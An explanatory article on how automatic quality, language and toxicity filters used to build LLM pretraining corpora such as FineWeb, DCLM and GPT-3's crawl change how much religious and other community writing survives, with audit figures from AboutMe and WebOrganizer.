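# Quality filters and the underrepresentation of religious, rural and fringe communities in language models

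## How is web text filtered before a model is trained on it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it processes a very large corpus and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of that corpus comes from the public web, but most of the public web never gets into it, because developers first run the pages they have collected through a series of automatic filters. These remove spam, duplicates, pornography, broken pages and text in unwanted languages, and often also pages that a scoring program rates as poor or offensive. There are billions of pages, and nobody reads them. The filters keep or remove a parish newsletter, a post on a farmers' forum or an astrologer's blog based on its web address, punctuation, vocabulary and similarity to text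 that a developer has picked out as good.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes quality filters as often excluding whole communities and topics. The concern is for religious writers, rural and less educated writers, and fringe communities, meaning people whose shared beliefs most institutions reject or ignore, such as occultists, practitioners of alternative medicine and conspiracy believers. "Fringe" refers here to their social position, not to whether their beliefs are true. People often make four claims together: that filters removed a community's text, that the community's share of the corpus fell, that the model knows less about it, and that the model treats its members worse. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how filtering and training work.

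### From crawl to corpus

Web text for training usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has released snapshots of the web since 2007. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), crawling at that scale takes money and expertise, and many corpora start from the archive instead. *CCNet* (2019), by Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, puts one monthly snapshot at roughly 3 billion pages, which is still only part of the web. The crawler follows links from a seed list of addresses that began as a crowdsourced effort in 2008, so a site that nobody links to, or that requires a login, is likely to be missing before any filter runs.

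FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, is a convenient example because Penedo and colleagues, who built it at the company Hugging Face, documented every step. They first used a URL blocklist, a list of web addresses, to discard pages from adult sites without examining their text. They then ran Trafilatura, a program designed to extract the article from a page's HTML code and leave out the menus, advertisements and cookie notices.

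The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier scores how likely each page is to be in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score 0.65 or above. Wenzek and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, while C4, an older and widely used corpus, required 0.99 from a different program, according to the table of filters in *AboutMe* (2024). This step is the largest single cut because most of the web is not in English. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that 24.3% of pages in a sample of 2026 snapshots passed the language check of one English-only pipeline. The step could also remove some English pages. The identifier that Wenzek and colleagues used was trained on Wikipedia and two other collections, and a page in dialect, or one with many Arabic or Hebrew terms, may well score lower than newspaper prose.

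Pages then go through rule-based checks, which are simple counts over a page. FineWeb uses one set from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model, which measures the number of words, the presence of very common words and the amount of repetition. It also uses rules from C4, such as one that drops pages containing the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket (a sign of program code). Penedo and colleagues left out a C4 rule that deletes every line without final punctuation, because it removed about 30% of all tokens. To find rules that removed less text, they compared two versions of an old snapshot, one known to be better than the other, on more than 50 statistics. They derived 16 candidate rules from the comparison and trained a small model to test each. They kept three, which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters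 are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these three rules removed about 22% of tokens.

None of those rules refers to subject matter, but they almost certainly affect some kinds of writing more than others. Hymns and psalms, for example, have short lines, and a litany repeats the same response after every petition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records a similar problem with technical writing, where MassiveText-style rules at their standard thresholds removed a substantial amount of good material.

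Deduplication removes copies. FineWeb's method computes a numerical fingerprint of each page, groups pages that are at least about 75% alike, and keeps one from each group at random. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, they lost up to 90% of the oldest ones, and the text that remained was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately. Wenzek and colleagues deduplicated by paragraph instead, and found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text. Under this method, a frequently quoted passage of scripture counts as a duplicate, just as a cookie notice does.

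The order of steps varies. Wenzek and colleagues remove duplicates before identifying languages because stray English notices on pages in other languages cause errors in language identification. FineWeb has 36 trillion tokens left after its first round of checks, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion after applying C4's rules and its own. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 33.2% of pages that pass the language check survive the whole FineWeb pipeline, compared with 46.8% for C4.

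Developers often add two more filters, both small models. A quality classifier gives each page a quality score, and a toxicity classifier scores how hateful, abusive or offensive a text is. In place of a toxicity classifier, C4 uses a word blocklist, a cruder method that discards any page containing a listed word, whatever the context. The Dolma corpus uses both rules and a classifier against toxic text, MassiveText used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages, and FineWeb uses only a blocklist of adult sites for this purpose. Word lists and toxicity classifiers each make their own errors on text that mentions religion.

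### Why developers filter

Developers filter web text because filtering raises models' test scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a quality classifier had rated as educational. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%. Filtering also reduces the computing needed for training. The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while matching that score with the next-best open corpus took about 300 billion tokens.

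The benchmarks are school examinations, so a filter that selects for schooling will help a model pass them. "Quality" has a similarly narrow meaning in this literature. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself only a proxy for benchmark performance. The paper explicitly does not treat quality as a property of the document. When such a filter rejects a sermon or a page about a herbal remedy, it is predicting that the page will do little to raise benchmark scores, not judging the sermon badly written or the remedy useless.

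The need for heavy filtering is disputed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several open filtering recipes with the unfiltered pool and found that a model of 1 billion parameters reached its best loss, a measure of prediction error, on the unfiltered pool. Loss is a different measure from a benchmark score, but the result suggests that models can tolerate far more rough text than the standard recipes allow. Some developers had doubts about quality classifiers earlier. *Dolma* (2024), for example, cites published arguments against them and uses only rules to judge quality.

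### Four ways to score a page

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that OpenAI trained for GPT-3 to distinguish raw Common Crawl text from a reference corpus, which is text chosen as an example of good quality. The reference corpus consisted of Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked in Reddit posts that earned at least three points from other users. The classifier scored every crawled page from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the reference corpus.

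Brown and colleagues then added chance. A fixed cutoff would have removed everything below it, and they wanted to keep a few unusual pages, so they kept a page whenever

np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) restates the rule as a cutoff that the computer draws afresh for each page. The left-hand side is a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields small values mostly and large ones rarely. In the software that Brown and colleagues used, the draw starts at 0 and exceeds a value *t* with probability (1 + *t*)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − *s* for *t*, where *s* is the page's score, gives

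chance of staying = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page is about 42% (1.1⁻⁹) at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.1. These figures use a Pareto distribution that starts at 0; many textbooks start it at 1, which would let every page pass. The rule keeps a few low-scoring pages, but a community whose pages mostly score low loses nearly all of them.

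The parameter 9 sets how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021) applied the same rule with its own classifier but used 3, which kept 24% of pages; 9 would have kept 6%. At 3, a page scoring 0.1 has about a 15% chance of being kept. For GPT-3, filtering and deduplication reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues trained the model on less than half of the filtered crawl, but on all of Wikipedia more than three times.

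Wenzek and colleagues used a different method that needs no examples of bad text. They trained a simple language model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the four before it, then measured its perplexity on every page. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each actual next token a probability of 1 in 200 on average (a geometric average), the perplexity is 200. Low perplexity means that a page reads like Wikipedia. They sorted the pages in each language by perplexity and split them into three equal parts, the head, the middle and the tail.

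Wenzek and colleagues found that the tail contained lists of keywords but also valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialised forums with their own jargon. For this reason they used the method only to sort text and did not delete the tail. CC-100, a later corpus from the same pipeline, kept only text of low perplexity and discarded the rest.

FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's ratings in place of a reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. They told it to focus on primary and middle school level because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Running such a large model over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they trained a small model to predict the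 ratings, using 410,000 of the pages for training and the other 50,000 to check it. They then scored the whole corpus with the small model and kept pages whose scores rounded to 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

The small classifier earned an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82% at predicting whether a page reaches 3. That figure measures agreement with Llama 3, and does not show that a teacher or anybody else would have judged the pages the same way. Penedo and colleagues found that the classifier strongly favours education, history, culture and politics over business, entertainment and travel.

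The last of the four comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing training corpora under equal conditions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short runs of words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of bad text, drawn at random from web pages that had already passed rule-based checks. The other half were examples of good text. They came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts in the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier scores every page, and the filter keeps the top 10%.

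Instruction data and forum answers are an unusual choice of examples of good writing, but they worked better than the traditional ones. Li and colleagues measured the average score of small test models over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Rule-based checks alone gave 27.5, a Wikipedia-style perplexity filter 29.0 and the fastText classifier 30.2. In a test with larger models, instruction data and forum answers gave 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a reference corpus like GPT-3's. Others have since adopted the classifier, and the recipe in *GneissWeb* (2025) runs it alongside one of its own.

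*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the classifier's examples of good text are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, not encyclopaedic or book-like prose. The classifier may therefore have learned to favour a format as well as a standard of quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines the classifier's errors and suggests that it has learned to treat news articles, and other pages not laid out as question and answer, as low quality. Those pages include testimony, liturgy and local news. A page headed "Why do Catholics go to confession?" would probably score higher than a priest's letter to the parish, even though both come from the same church.

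There is a further twist. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a classifier computes when it learns to separate a reference set from a crawl, as GPT-3's and DCLM's do. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, the score of a page *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where *p*_ref is the probability of meeting such a page in the reference set and *p*_web the probability of meeting it in the crawl. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by the ratio of the two probabilities. A page can be twice as typical of the reference set as another and still rank below it, if it is also four times as typical of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on ever stricter selections and found that benchmark scores generally rose, while prediction of the reference set itself often got worse.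 Such a filter works mainly by moving away from the ordinary web. If that is right, resemblance to Wikipedia or to chatbot answers will not save a page that also looks like millions of others, and everyday amateur writing is exposed on that side as well.

### Loss of text and loss of share

Two numbers describe how a filter affects a group. The retention rate is the fraction of the group's pages (or tokens) that the filter keeps. The amplification ratio is the group's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before. A group can lose most of its pages and still make up a larger share of the corpus. Suppose a crawl of a million pages includes 50,000 by members of some church, and a strict filter keeps 100,000 pages in all, 10,000 of them by church members. The group's retention rate is only 20%, but its share rises from 5% to 10%, an amplification ratio of 2.

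| | Before | After | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church members' pages | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| All other pages | 950,000 | 90,000 | 9.5% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Church members' share | 5% | 10% | |

The filter removes 80% of the church's text but doubles its share of the corpus, giving it an amplification ratio of 2. In general, the ratio equals the group's retention rate divided by that of the whole corpus, here 20% over 10%, so a group gains share whenever it loses a smaller fraction of its text than the corpus as a whole. A group can also keep most of its text and still lose share, as the church would under a mild filter that kept 90% of the corpus but only 80% of the church's pages. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers both follow the pattern in the table for religious pages.

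The number that matters depends on how the developer trains the model. If the model will see a fixed number of pages, say 100,000, a random draw from the unfiltered crawl would include 5,000 by church members, and a draw from the filtered corpus would include 10,000. The model therefore sees more pages by church members after filtering, but only those most like the developer's idea of good text. These pages can be less varied even though there are more of them, and neither number measures that loss of variety.

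Auditors also have to state which stage of the pipeline they use as a baseline, because retention rates multiply from step to step. FineWeb-Edu holds under 4% of the tokens that remained after FineWeb's first round of checks, and a study that starts from the finished FineWeb cannot detect what the language identifier or the punctuation rules removed earlier.

### The choice of baseline

Whether a community is underrepresented in the filtered corpus depends on the comparison, and there are at least three to choose from. Comparing its share of the corpus with its share of the crawl shows whether the filter keeps its pages at the same rate as other pages. Comparing it with the community's share of the population shows whether its members are represented in proportion to their numbers. Comparing it with the community's share of the model's users shows whether the people who ask the questions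 are proportionately represented in the training text. Suppose the church in the example has 20% of a country's population and 8% of a chatbot's users. If it has 10% of the filtered corpus, it is overrepresented relative to the crawl, underrepresented relative to the population and slightly overrepresented relative to the users.

Most audits use the crawl as their baseline because it can be counted. This isolates the effect of the filter but leaves out any imbalance already in the crawl. *AboutMe*, which studies websites through the pages on which their owners introduce themselves, gives a rough idea of that imbalance. Most of the sites belong to organisations. Among those run by individuals, most owners work in creative or media occupations, and a large proportion of all the sites have ties to places in the United States. Even a filter that favoured no group could therefore produce a corpus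 in which farm workers are barely represented.

Text by a community is also different from text about it. An encyclopaedia entry on Pentecostalism, a newspaper report on a snake-handling church and a Pentecostal's own account of being healed would probably all be counted under "religion", but only the last is written by a member of the community. Word counts are an even looser measure of how well a community is represented. Penedo and colleagues report that "christian" is relatively overrepresented in FineWeb, but "dating" is among the words more distinctively associated with it. A filter could keep the encyclopaedia entry and drop the personal account, so that the topic's share of the data stayed the same while more of the text came from outsiders. Auditors can detect this only if they know who wrote each page, which is why self-descriptions like those in *AboutMe* are worth collecting.

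### What developers disclose

Outsiders can inspect the filter for a few models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a pipeline that sorts pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality grades, making 480 bins from which the developers draw a chosen mixture. The builders of FineWeb and DCLM released their data and code along with their descriptions. Other reports give less detail. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) names the criteria by which in-house models grade each page, including factual accuracy, grammatical correctness and safety, and mentions a separate classifier for content that its policy prohibits, but it describes these only in general terms. Grading for factual accuracy could sharply lower the scores of pages on alternative medicine or astrology, depending on how the models apply it. The company behind the Beam model used its own parser and bought crawls to supplement Common Crawl, so outsiders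 cannot fully reconstruct even the unfiltered data.

Some of the best-known AI companies disclose the least about how they make their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure questions, 34 of which cover the data, computing and methods used to make the model. Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none of the 34, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic satisfied at most three each. Three of the questions cover how and why a company processes its data, including how it filters it. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the questions had also become stricter. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer most of them.

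A company can release a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, and still disclose little about the model. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), according to its accompanying summary, although anyone can download their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The scores are for the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

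Researchers audit the filters available to them, mostly FineWeb's, DCLM's and reconstructions of older ones such as GPT-3's. It is uncertain whether their findings apply to the most widely used chatbots. With a closed model, outsiders can only question the finished product. If its answers show little knowledge of Pentecostal practice, the cause may be the crawl, a filter, the mixture of topics, or post-training, the later stages in which a developer trains the model how to answer and what to refuse.

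## Do quality classifiers remove religious writing?

A strict quality classifier removes most religious writing, because it removes most writing of every kind. But in two audits of open filters that give figures for religion, religious pages often survive at a higher rate than the average page, which raises their share of the corpus. How much it rises depends heavily on the classifier. Classifiers also favour some kinds of religious writing, and probably some religions, over others.

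### Church websites in *AboutMe*

For *AboutMe*, Li Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million websites with a self-description page, identified by "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in its address. They used that page to determine who ran the site, and applied the filters to one other page chosen at random from the same site. A page therefore counts as religious here if a church or a believer published it, even if it isn't about religion.

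They then sorted the self-descriptions by vocabulary into 50 clusters of similar size. One cluster, whose most typical words are "god", "church" and "christ", holds 1.7% of the sites, or about 175,000.

The team tested ten filters. Four are classifiers built like GPT-3's, and they differ only in their reference corpus: Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages together (GPT-3's own recipe), Reddit-linked pages alone, pages that Wikipedia articles cite, and Wikipedia by itself. The others are the Wikipedia perplexity model of Wenzek and colleagues, the rules from Gopher, and four language identifiers, among them the fastText one that FineWeb uses. Since developers set their cutoffs in many different places, the team ran two contrasting tests on every filter that gives a score. The strict test kept only the pages with the top 10% of scores, and the mild test dropped only the bottom 10%. (Two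 of the language identifiers gave so many pages the same score that exact cuts were impossible.)

Three filters clearly raised religion's share in the strict test.

| Filter | Religious pages kept | Religion's share afterwards (1.7% before) | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText language identification | 21% | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 19% | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia-references classifier | 14% | 2.4% | 1.4 |

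At this cutoff, even fastText removed 79% of the religious pages. No developer would set a language identifier this strictly, so the perplexity row is more realistic.

For each filter, Lucy and colleagues list the ten clusters that kept the most pages in the strict test and the ten that lost the most in the mild test. Religion is on neither list for the other three quality classifiers, including the reconstruction of GPT-3's. These classifiers could still remove much religious writing, because a cluster with many mid-scoring pages and few high-scoring ones could lose most of its share in the strict test without appearing on either list. For the GPT-3 reconstruction, the lists show only that religion kept at most about 16% of its pages in the strict test and lost at most about 12% in the mild one.

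The mild test is more reassuring because religion is not among the ten most-removed clusters for any filter. The Gopher rules, which give no score and have only one setting, removed 19% of pages in the law cluster and 47% in the fashion cluster. They removed somewhere between 22% and 32% of pages in the religion cluster, compared with about 28% across all sites.

Topic is correlated with place and length, so the team also ran regressions to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. They used art galleries as the baseline topic. Under Wikipedia perplexity, a page from the religion cluster scored 0.118 standard deviations higher than one from the art cluster, and only law had a larger advantage (0.121). Under fastText, the difference between religion and art was 0.276. Doubling a page's length added 0.206 to its fastText score, so a religious page scored about as well as an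 art page two and a half times as long.

These effects are modest. All the variables together explained about 8% of the variation in perplexity scores and 17.5% of that in fastText scores, so knowing that a church published a page does little to predict whether a filter will keep it. The audit also left out religious writers who have no "about" page, such as a prayer group on a forum or a preacher who writes only on social media.

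### Why running prose scores well

The clusters at the bottom of the rankings explain much of the result. The mild test using Wikipedia perplexity removed 24% of pages in the fashion cluster and 23% in the online-shop cluster. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from clusters like these and found lists of product names and specifications, often from sites whose main content was probably pictures. Removing such pages raises the share of text written in full sentences, which religious sites have plenty of in their sermons, statements of belief and letters from missionaries. Some of the rules are also very easy for such text to pass. For example, one of Gopher's rules requires a page to contain at least two of eight common words ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"), and the first sentence of almost any sermon would meet it.

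Fluent prose cannot be the whole explanation. Religion gained under the perplexity model trained on Wikipedia but did not appear on any list under the classifier that was also trained on Wikipedia. The two filters' topic rankings have a correlation of only 0.38, while the perplexity model's ranking has a correlation of 0.86 with that of the fastText language identifier.

A likely reason is that the perplexity model predicts each word from the few before it, so it largely tests for ordinary English word order. The classifier depends more on subject. It gave its highest scores to clusters that Wikipedia covers heavily, such as universities, film and music. A sermon is written in ordinary English, but its vocabulary differs from that of a film biography. Under the Wikipedia-references classifier, religion did well, as did clubs, schools and local community groups, perhaps because Wikipedia articles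 cite many pages from such institutions.

Longer pages scored higher under nearly all the model-based filters in *AboutMe*, which favors a 3,000-word sermon, but Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier can also learn to favor short texts. They trained one with OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, as its reference corpus. The OpenOrca texts were shorter than the web pages used as examples of bad text, so the classifier learned to score short texts higher. Removing the longer texts from OpenOrca did not fix this. The bias went away only when they also chose short web pages as the bad examples. DCLM's classifier learned partly from instruction data too, so it could conceivably score long sermons lower, but nobody appears to have tested that.

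### Religion's share under FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

The quality filters in *AboutMe* are all older designs. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured two newer ones, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They used rule-based checks and deduplication to reduce 1.6 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text to 200 billion. They then used their tool, WebOrganizer, to label each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, where format means the page's style, purpose and origin.

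Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a very large language model, labeled a sample of pages, and the team trained two small classifiers to imitate it on the rest. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers' labels matched its labels 93.5% of the time for topic and 91.8% for format. The "Religion" topic includes spirituality, so it probably covers pages on chakras as well as catechisms. Each page has only one topic, so a bishop's statement on an election might well be labeled as politics. The scheme sorts pages by subject, regardless of who wrote them, so its figure for religion (4.8% of the corpus) is not comparable with the 1.7% in *AboutMe*.

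To imitate how a developer would choose pages, Wettig and colleagues scored the whole corpus with each quality classifier and kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the total. They also tuned a mixture of topics to two benchmarks. Multiplying each selection's total by their percentage for religion gives the amount of religious text in it. The table includes a random draw for comparison.

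| | Total tokens | Religion's share | Religious tokens | Religious text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned corpus | 200 billion | 4.8% | 9.6 billion | |
| Random draw | 30 billion | 4.8% | 1.4 billion | 15% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 30 billion | 8.1% | 2.4 billion | 25% |
| DCLM classifier | 30 billion | 5.7% | 1.7 billion | 18% |
| Mixture tuned to two benchmarks | 30 billion | 3.2% | 1.0 billion | 10% |

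Selection with FineWeb-Edu discards about 7.2 billion of the 9.6 billion religious tokens, but religion's share of the corpus rises by about 70%. The selected text contains a billion more religious tokens than a random draw of the same size.

Under FineWeb-Edu, only history (4.0 times its former share), science and technology (3.8 times) and health (2.2 times) gained more than religion. Entertainment and games each fell to about a fifth of their former share. Religion probably gained because the classifier learned to predict Llama 3's ratings, and Llama 3 rated explanations of doctrine, scripture and church history as educational. The DCLM classifier changed the balance of topics less. It raised religion's share by about a fifth, a gain similar to that of health.

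The exact percentages apply only to this experiment. The released FineWeb-Edu corpus keeps about 9% of a different starting corpus, and a stricter cut might shift the shares further. For DCLM, *Olmix* (2026), a paper on mixing training data, provides a much larger check. It counts 277.8 billion tokens about religion in the full DCLM corpus, which is 45% of the count for politics and 65% of the count for science. The corresponding ratios in the 30-billion-token selection are 46% and 68%, so the small experiment seems to be a good guide to the full corpus. The same table lists another 24.7 billion religious tokens in a collection of scientific PDFs, so some religious writing, presumably the more scholarly part, enters training without passing through a web filter.

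The last row of the table is the exception to the pattern. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would best suit both MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Religion's share in that mixture fell to 3.2%. It was 3.7% for MMLU alone and 4.9% for HellaSwag alone, the latter almost exactly its share of the cleaned corpus. The experiment gives no sign that extra religious text helps a model do better on these tests, so religion's gain under FineWeb-Edu is probably a by-product of what Llama 3 rated as educational.

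A developer who chooses the mixture of topics directly can therefore undo the gain. *Olmo 3*, for example, grades quality within each topic, so a cut at the same level in every topic would remove the same proportion of sermons as of recipes. Religion's final share would then depend on the weight the developers gave it.

### Which religious writing survives

WebOrganizer's format labels help to show whether two billion tokens of religious text are mostly personal testimony or mostly encyclopaedia entries. There is no separate label for sermons or scripture, but many religious genres clearly fit an existing one. A convert's account of losing and finding faith would usually be a personal blog, a parish notice would be news from an organisation, a hymn would be creative writing, and a recorded sermon would be a transcript. An entry on the Council of Nicaea would be a knowledge article, a label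 that Wettig and colleagues reserve for neutral writing on a moderated platform or from a reputable source.

The figures below are shares of all text, on every topic.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment section or forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays and other professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
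| News from an organisation | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Organisation's "about" page | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Personal "about" page | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

FineWeb-Edu selection increases the share of reference works and scholarship in the corpus. Knowledge articles rise to 4.2 times their former share and academic writing to 3.6 times. Personal blogs fall to 0.7 times their former share, and personal "about" pages, where people introduce themselves, fall to 0.1 times (from unrounded figures).

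DCLM's classifier has quite different effects. Blogs gain slightly, transcripts double their share, and creative writing nearly triples, while organisations' news and "about" pages fall to about a fifth of their former share. These figures support the suggestion in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* that the classifier gives news lower scores, but it does not seem to penalise testimony and verse. A congregation whose members blog would be better represented after DCLM's filtering than one that mainly posts announcements.

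To get from these shares to religious writing in particular, one has to know how topic and format combine. Suppose that they are independent, so that religious text has the same mixture of formats as everything else. Then

religious blog tokens = total tokens × religion's share × blogs' share,

and the same goes for knowledge articles.

| | Religious blogs | Religious knowledge articles | Blogs per article, by volume |
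|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned corpus | 2.20 billion | 0.35 billion | 6.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.39 billion | 0.37 billion | 1.1 |
| DCLM | 0.44 billion | 0.12 billion | 3.8 |

By this calculation, the cleaned corpus contains about six times as much religious blogging as religious reference writing, but after selection with FineWeb-Edu the two are roughly equal.

Treating the topic and format labels as independent is a fair approximation before filtering. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between them at about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that either label determines the other. After filtering, independence is only an assumption, and the table contains evidence against it. The table shows more religious knowledge articles after FineWeb-Edu selection (0.37 billion tokens) than before (0.35 billion), although a filter cannot add text.

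The true change is therefore probably somewhat smaller. Across all topics, 63% of the text in knowledge articles survived FineWeb-Edu selection. If between 63% and 100% of the text in religious articles survived, along with the 18% of religious blog text inferred from the table, the selection would hold 1.1 to 1.8 times as much religious blogging as religious reference writing, still far below the ratio of six before selection.

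However, filtering does not necessarily reduce the amount of religious blog text in a training set of a given size. A random draw of 30 billion tokens would contain about 0.33 billion tokens of religious blogs, slightly less than the 0.39 billion in the FineWeb-Edu selection, because the increase in religious content offsets the decrease in blogs. On the same assumptions, the selection would contain four to seven times as much religious reference writing as a random draw. It would have about as much writing by believers about their own lives, but much more by outsiders and specialists explaining what believers think.

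A count of pages for each combination of topic and format after filtering would settle the matter. Wettig and colleagues do not publish one, but they have released the labelled corpus, so anyone with enough computing power could produce it. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) labels each of over a million Romanian pages by topic, format and educational value, but it reports topic shares only in charts and does not break them down by format.

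The English figures may not hold for other languages. In their data, food and dining made up a similar share of Romanian and English web text before filtering, but filtering by educational value raised the topic's share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The effect of filtering on religious text could also differ between languages.

Sermons are even harder to trace. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of text types in training data, groups them with other opinionated writing. This category contains 416 billion tokens in the study's English corpus, with no separate figure for sermons.

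### The balance between religious traditions

All these figures treat religion as a single category. The *AboutMe* cluster's vocabulary is Christian, so its gains are evidence about church websites. A mosque's or Hindu temple's website could be in that cluster or in any of the other 49. WebOrganizer's label covers every tradition, so a rise from 4.8% to 8.1% could hide losses for several of them.

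Lucy and colleagues also recorded the roles that individuals claim on their "about" pages and tested those that appear on at least 1,000 sites. In the strict fastText test, the filter kept pages from 32% of self-described Christians, 31% of Catholics, 31% of missionaries and 29% of youth pastors, compared with 17% of individuals generally. No Muslim, Hindu, Jewish or Buddhist role appears in the published lists. That may mean only that too few people described themselves that way, or that the results for those roles were unremarkable.

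Atheists did nearly as well under fastText (28%), and better than any religious group under the quality classifiers. They are in the top ten for the GPT-3 reconstruction (32%) and the classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages (31%), where no religious role appears. This may be because both classifiers learned at least partly from pages that Reddit users had shared, but the result is based on only about a thousand sites.

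Language identification probably removes a larger share of writing from other religious traditions than from Christianity. Lucy and colleagues found that identifiers sometimes mislabel English passages containing names from outside the English-speaking world, and give low scores to pages that mix languages. A temple's site with Sanskrit verses, or a mosque's with Arabic prayers, contains such names and mixes languages.

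In the fastText regression, a site in the United States scores 0.186 standard deviations higher than one in India with the same topic, length and type of owner. This figure combines the effects of region and of being in a mainly English-speaking country. The difference would cancel about two thirds of the 0.276 bonus for the religion cluster. This rough calculation shows how a gap between religious traditions could arise but doesn't measure one, because the effects may not simply add up and India has many churches as well as temples.

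Counting the names of religions does not show whether quality classifiers remove religious writing, because those names often appear alongside dating-site vocabulary. Penedo and colleagues found this vocabulary around "christian" in FineWeb. It also surrounds the other religions' names, and "singles" is even more strongly associated with "jewish", "buddhist" and "hindu" than with "christian".

No audit appears to report what share of each religious tradition's text any current quality classifier keeps. WebOrganizer's developers suggest dividing its topics further, and finer labels within "Religion" would be enough for such an audit.

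### Scripture in small languages

In most of the world's written languages, religious text is overrepresented and can make up nearly all of the available writing. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extended the FineWeb pipeline to languages other than English, starting from the roughly 60% of crawled pages that had failed FineWeb's English check. They produced corpora for 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of these (about 70%), more than half of the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. The team inspected over 500 of the languages by hand and found many corpora that consisted almost entirely of such material.

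Only 474 of these 1,868 corpora contain more than 1,000 documents, and about a third contain 100 or fewer. The pipeline uses rules instead of a quality classifier, so no classifier is responsible. One cause is that religious organisations translate scripture in order to spread it, and have done so for languages in which hardly anyone else publishes online. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that Bible text exists in over 2,000. It notes that many translations are free to use, and that the chapter and verse divisions make it trivial to match passages across languages.

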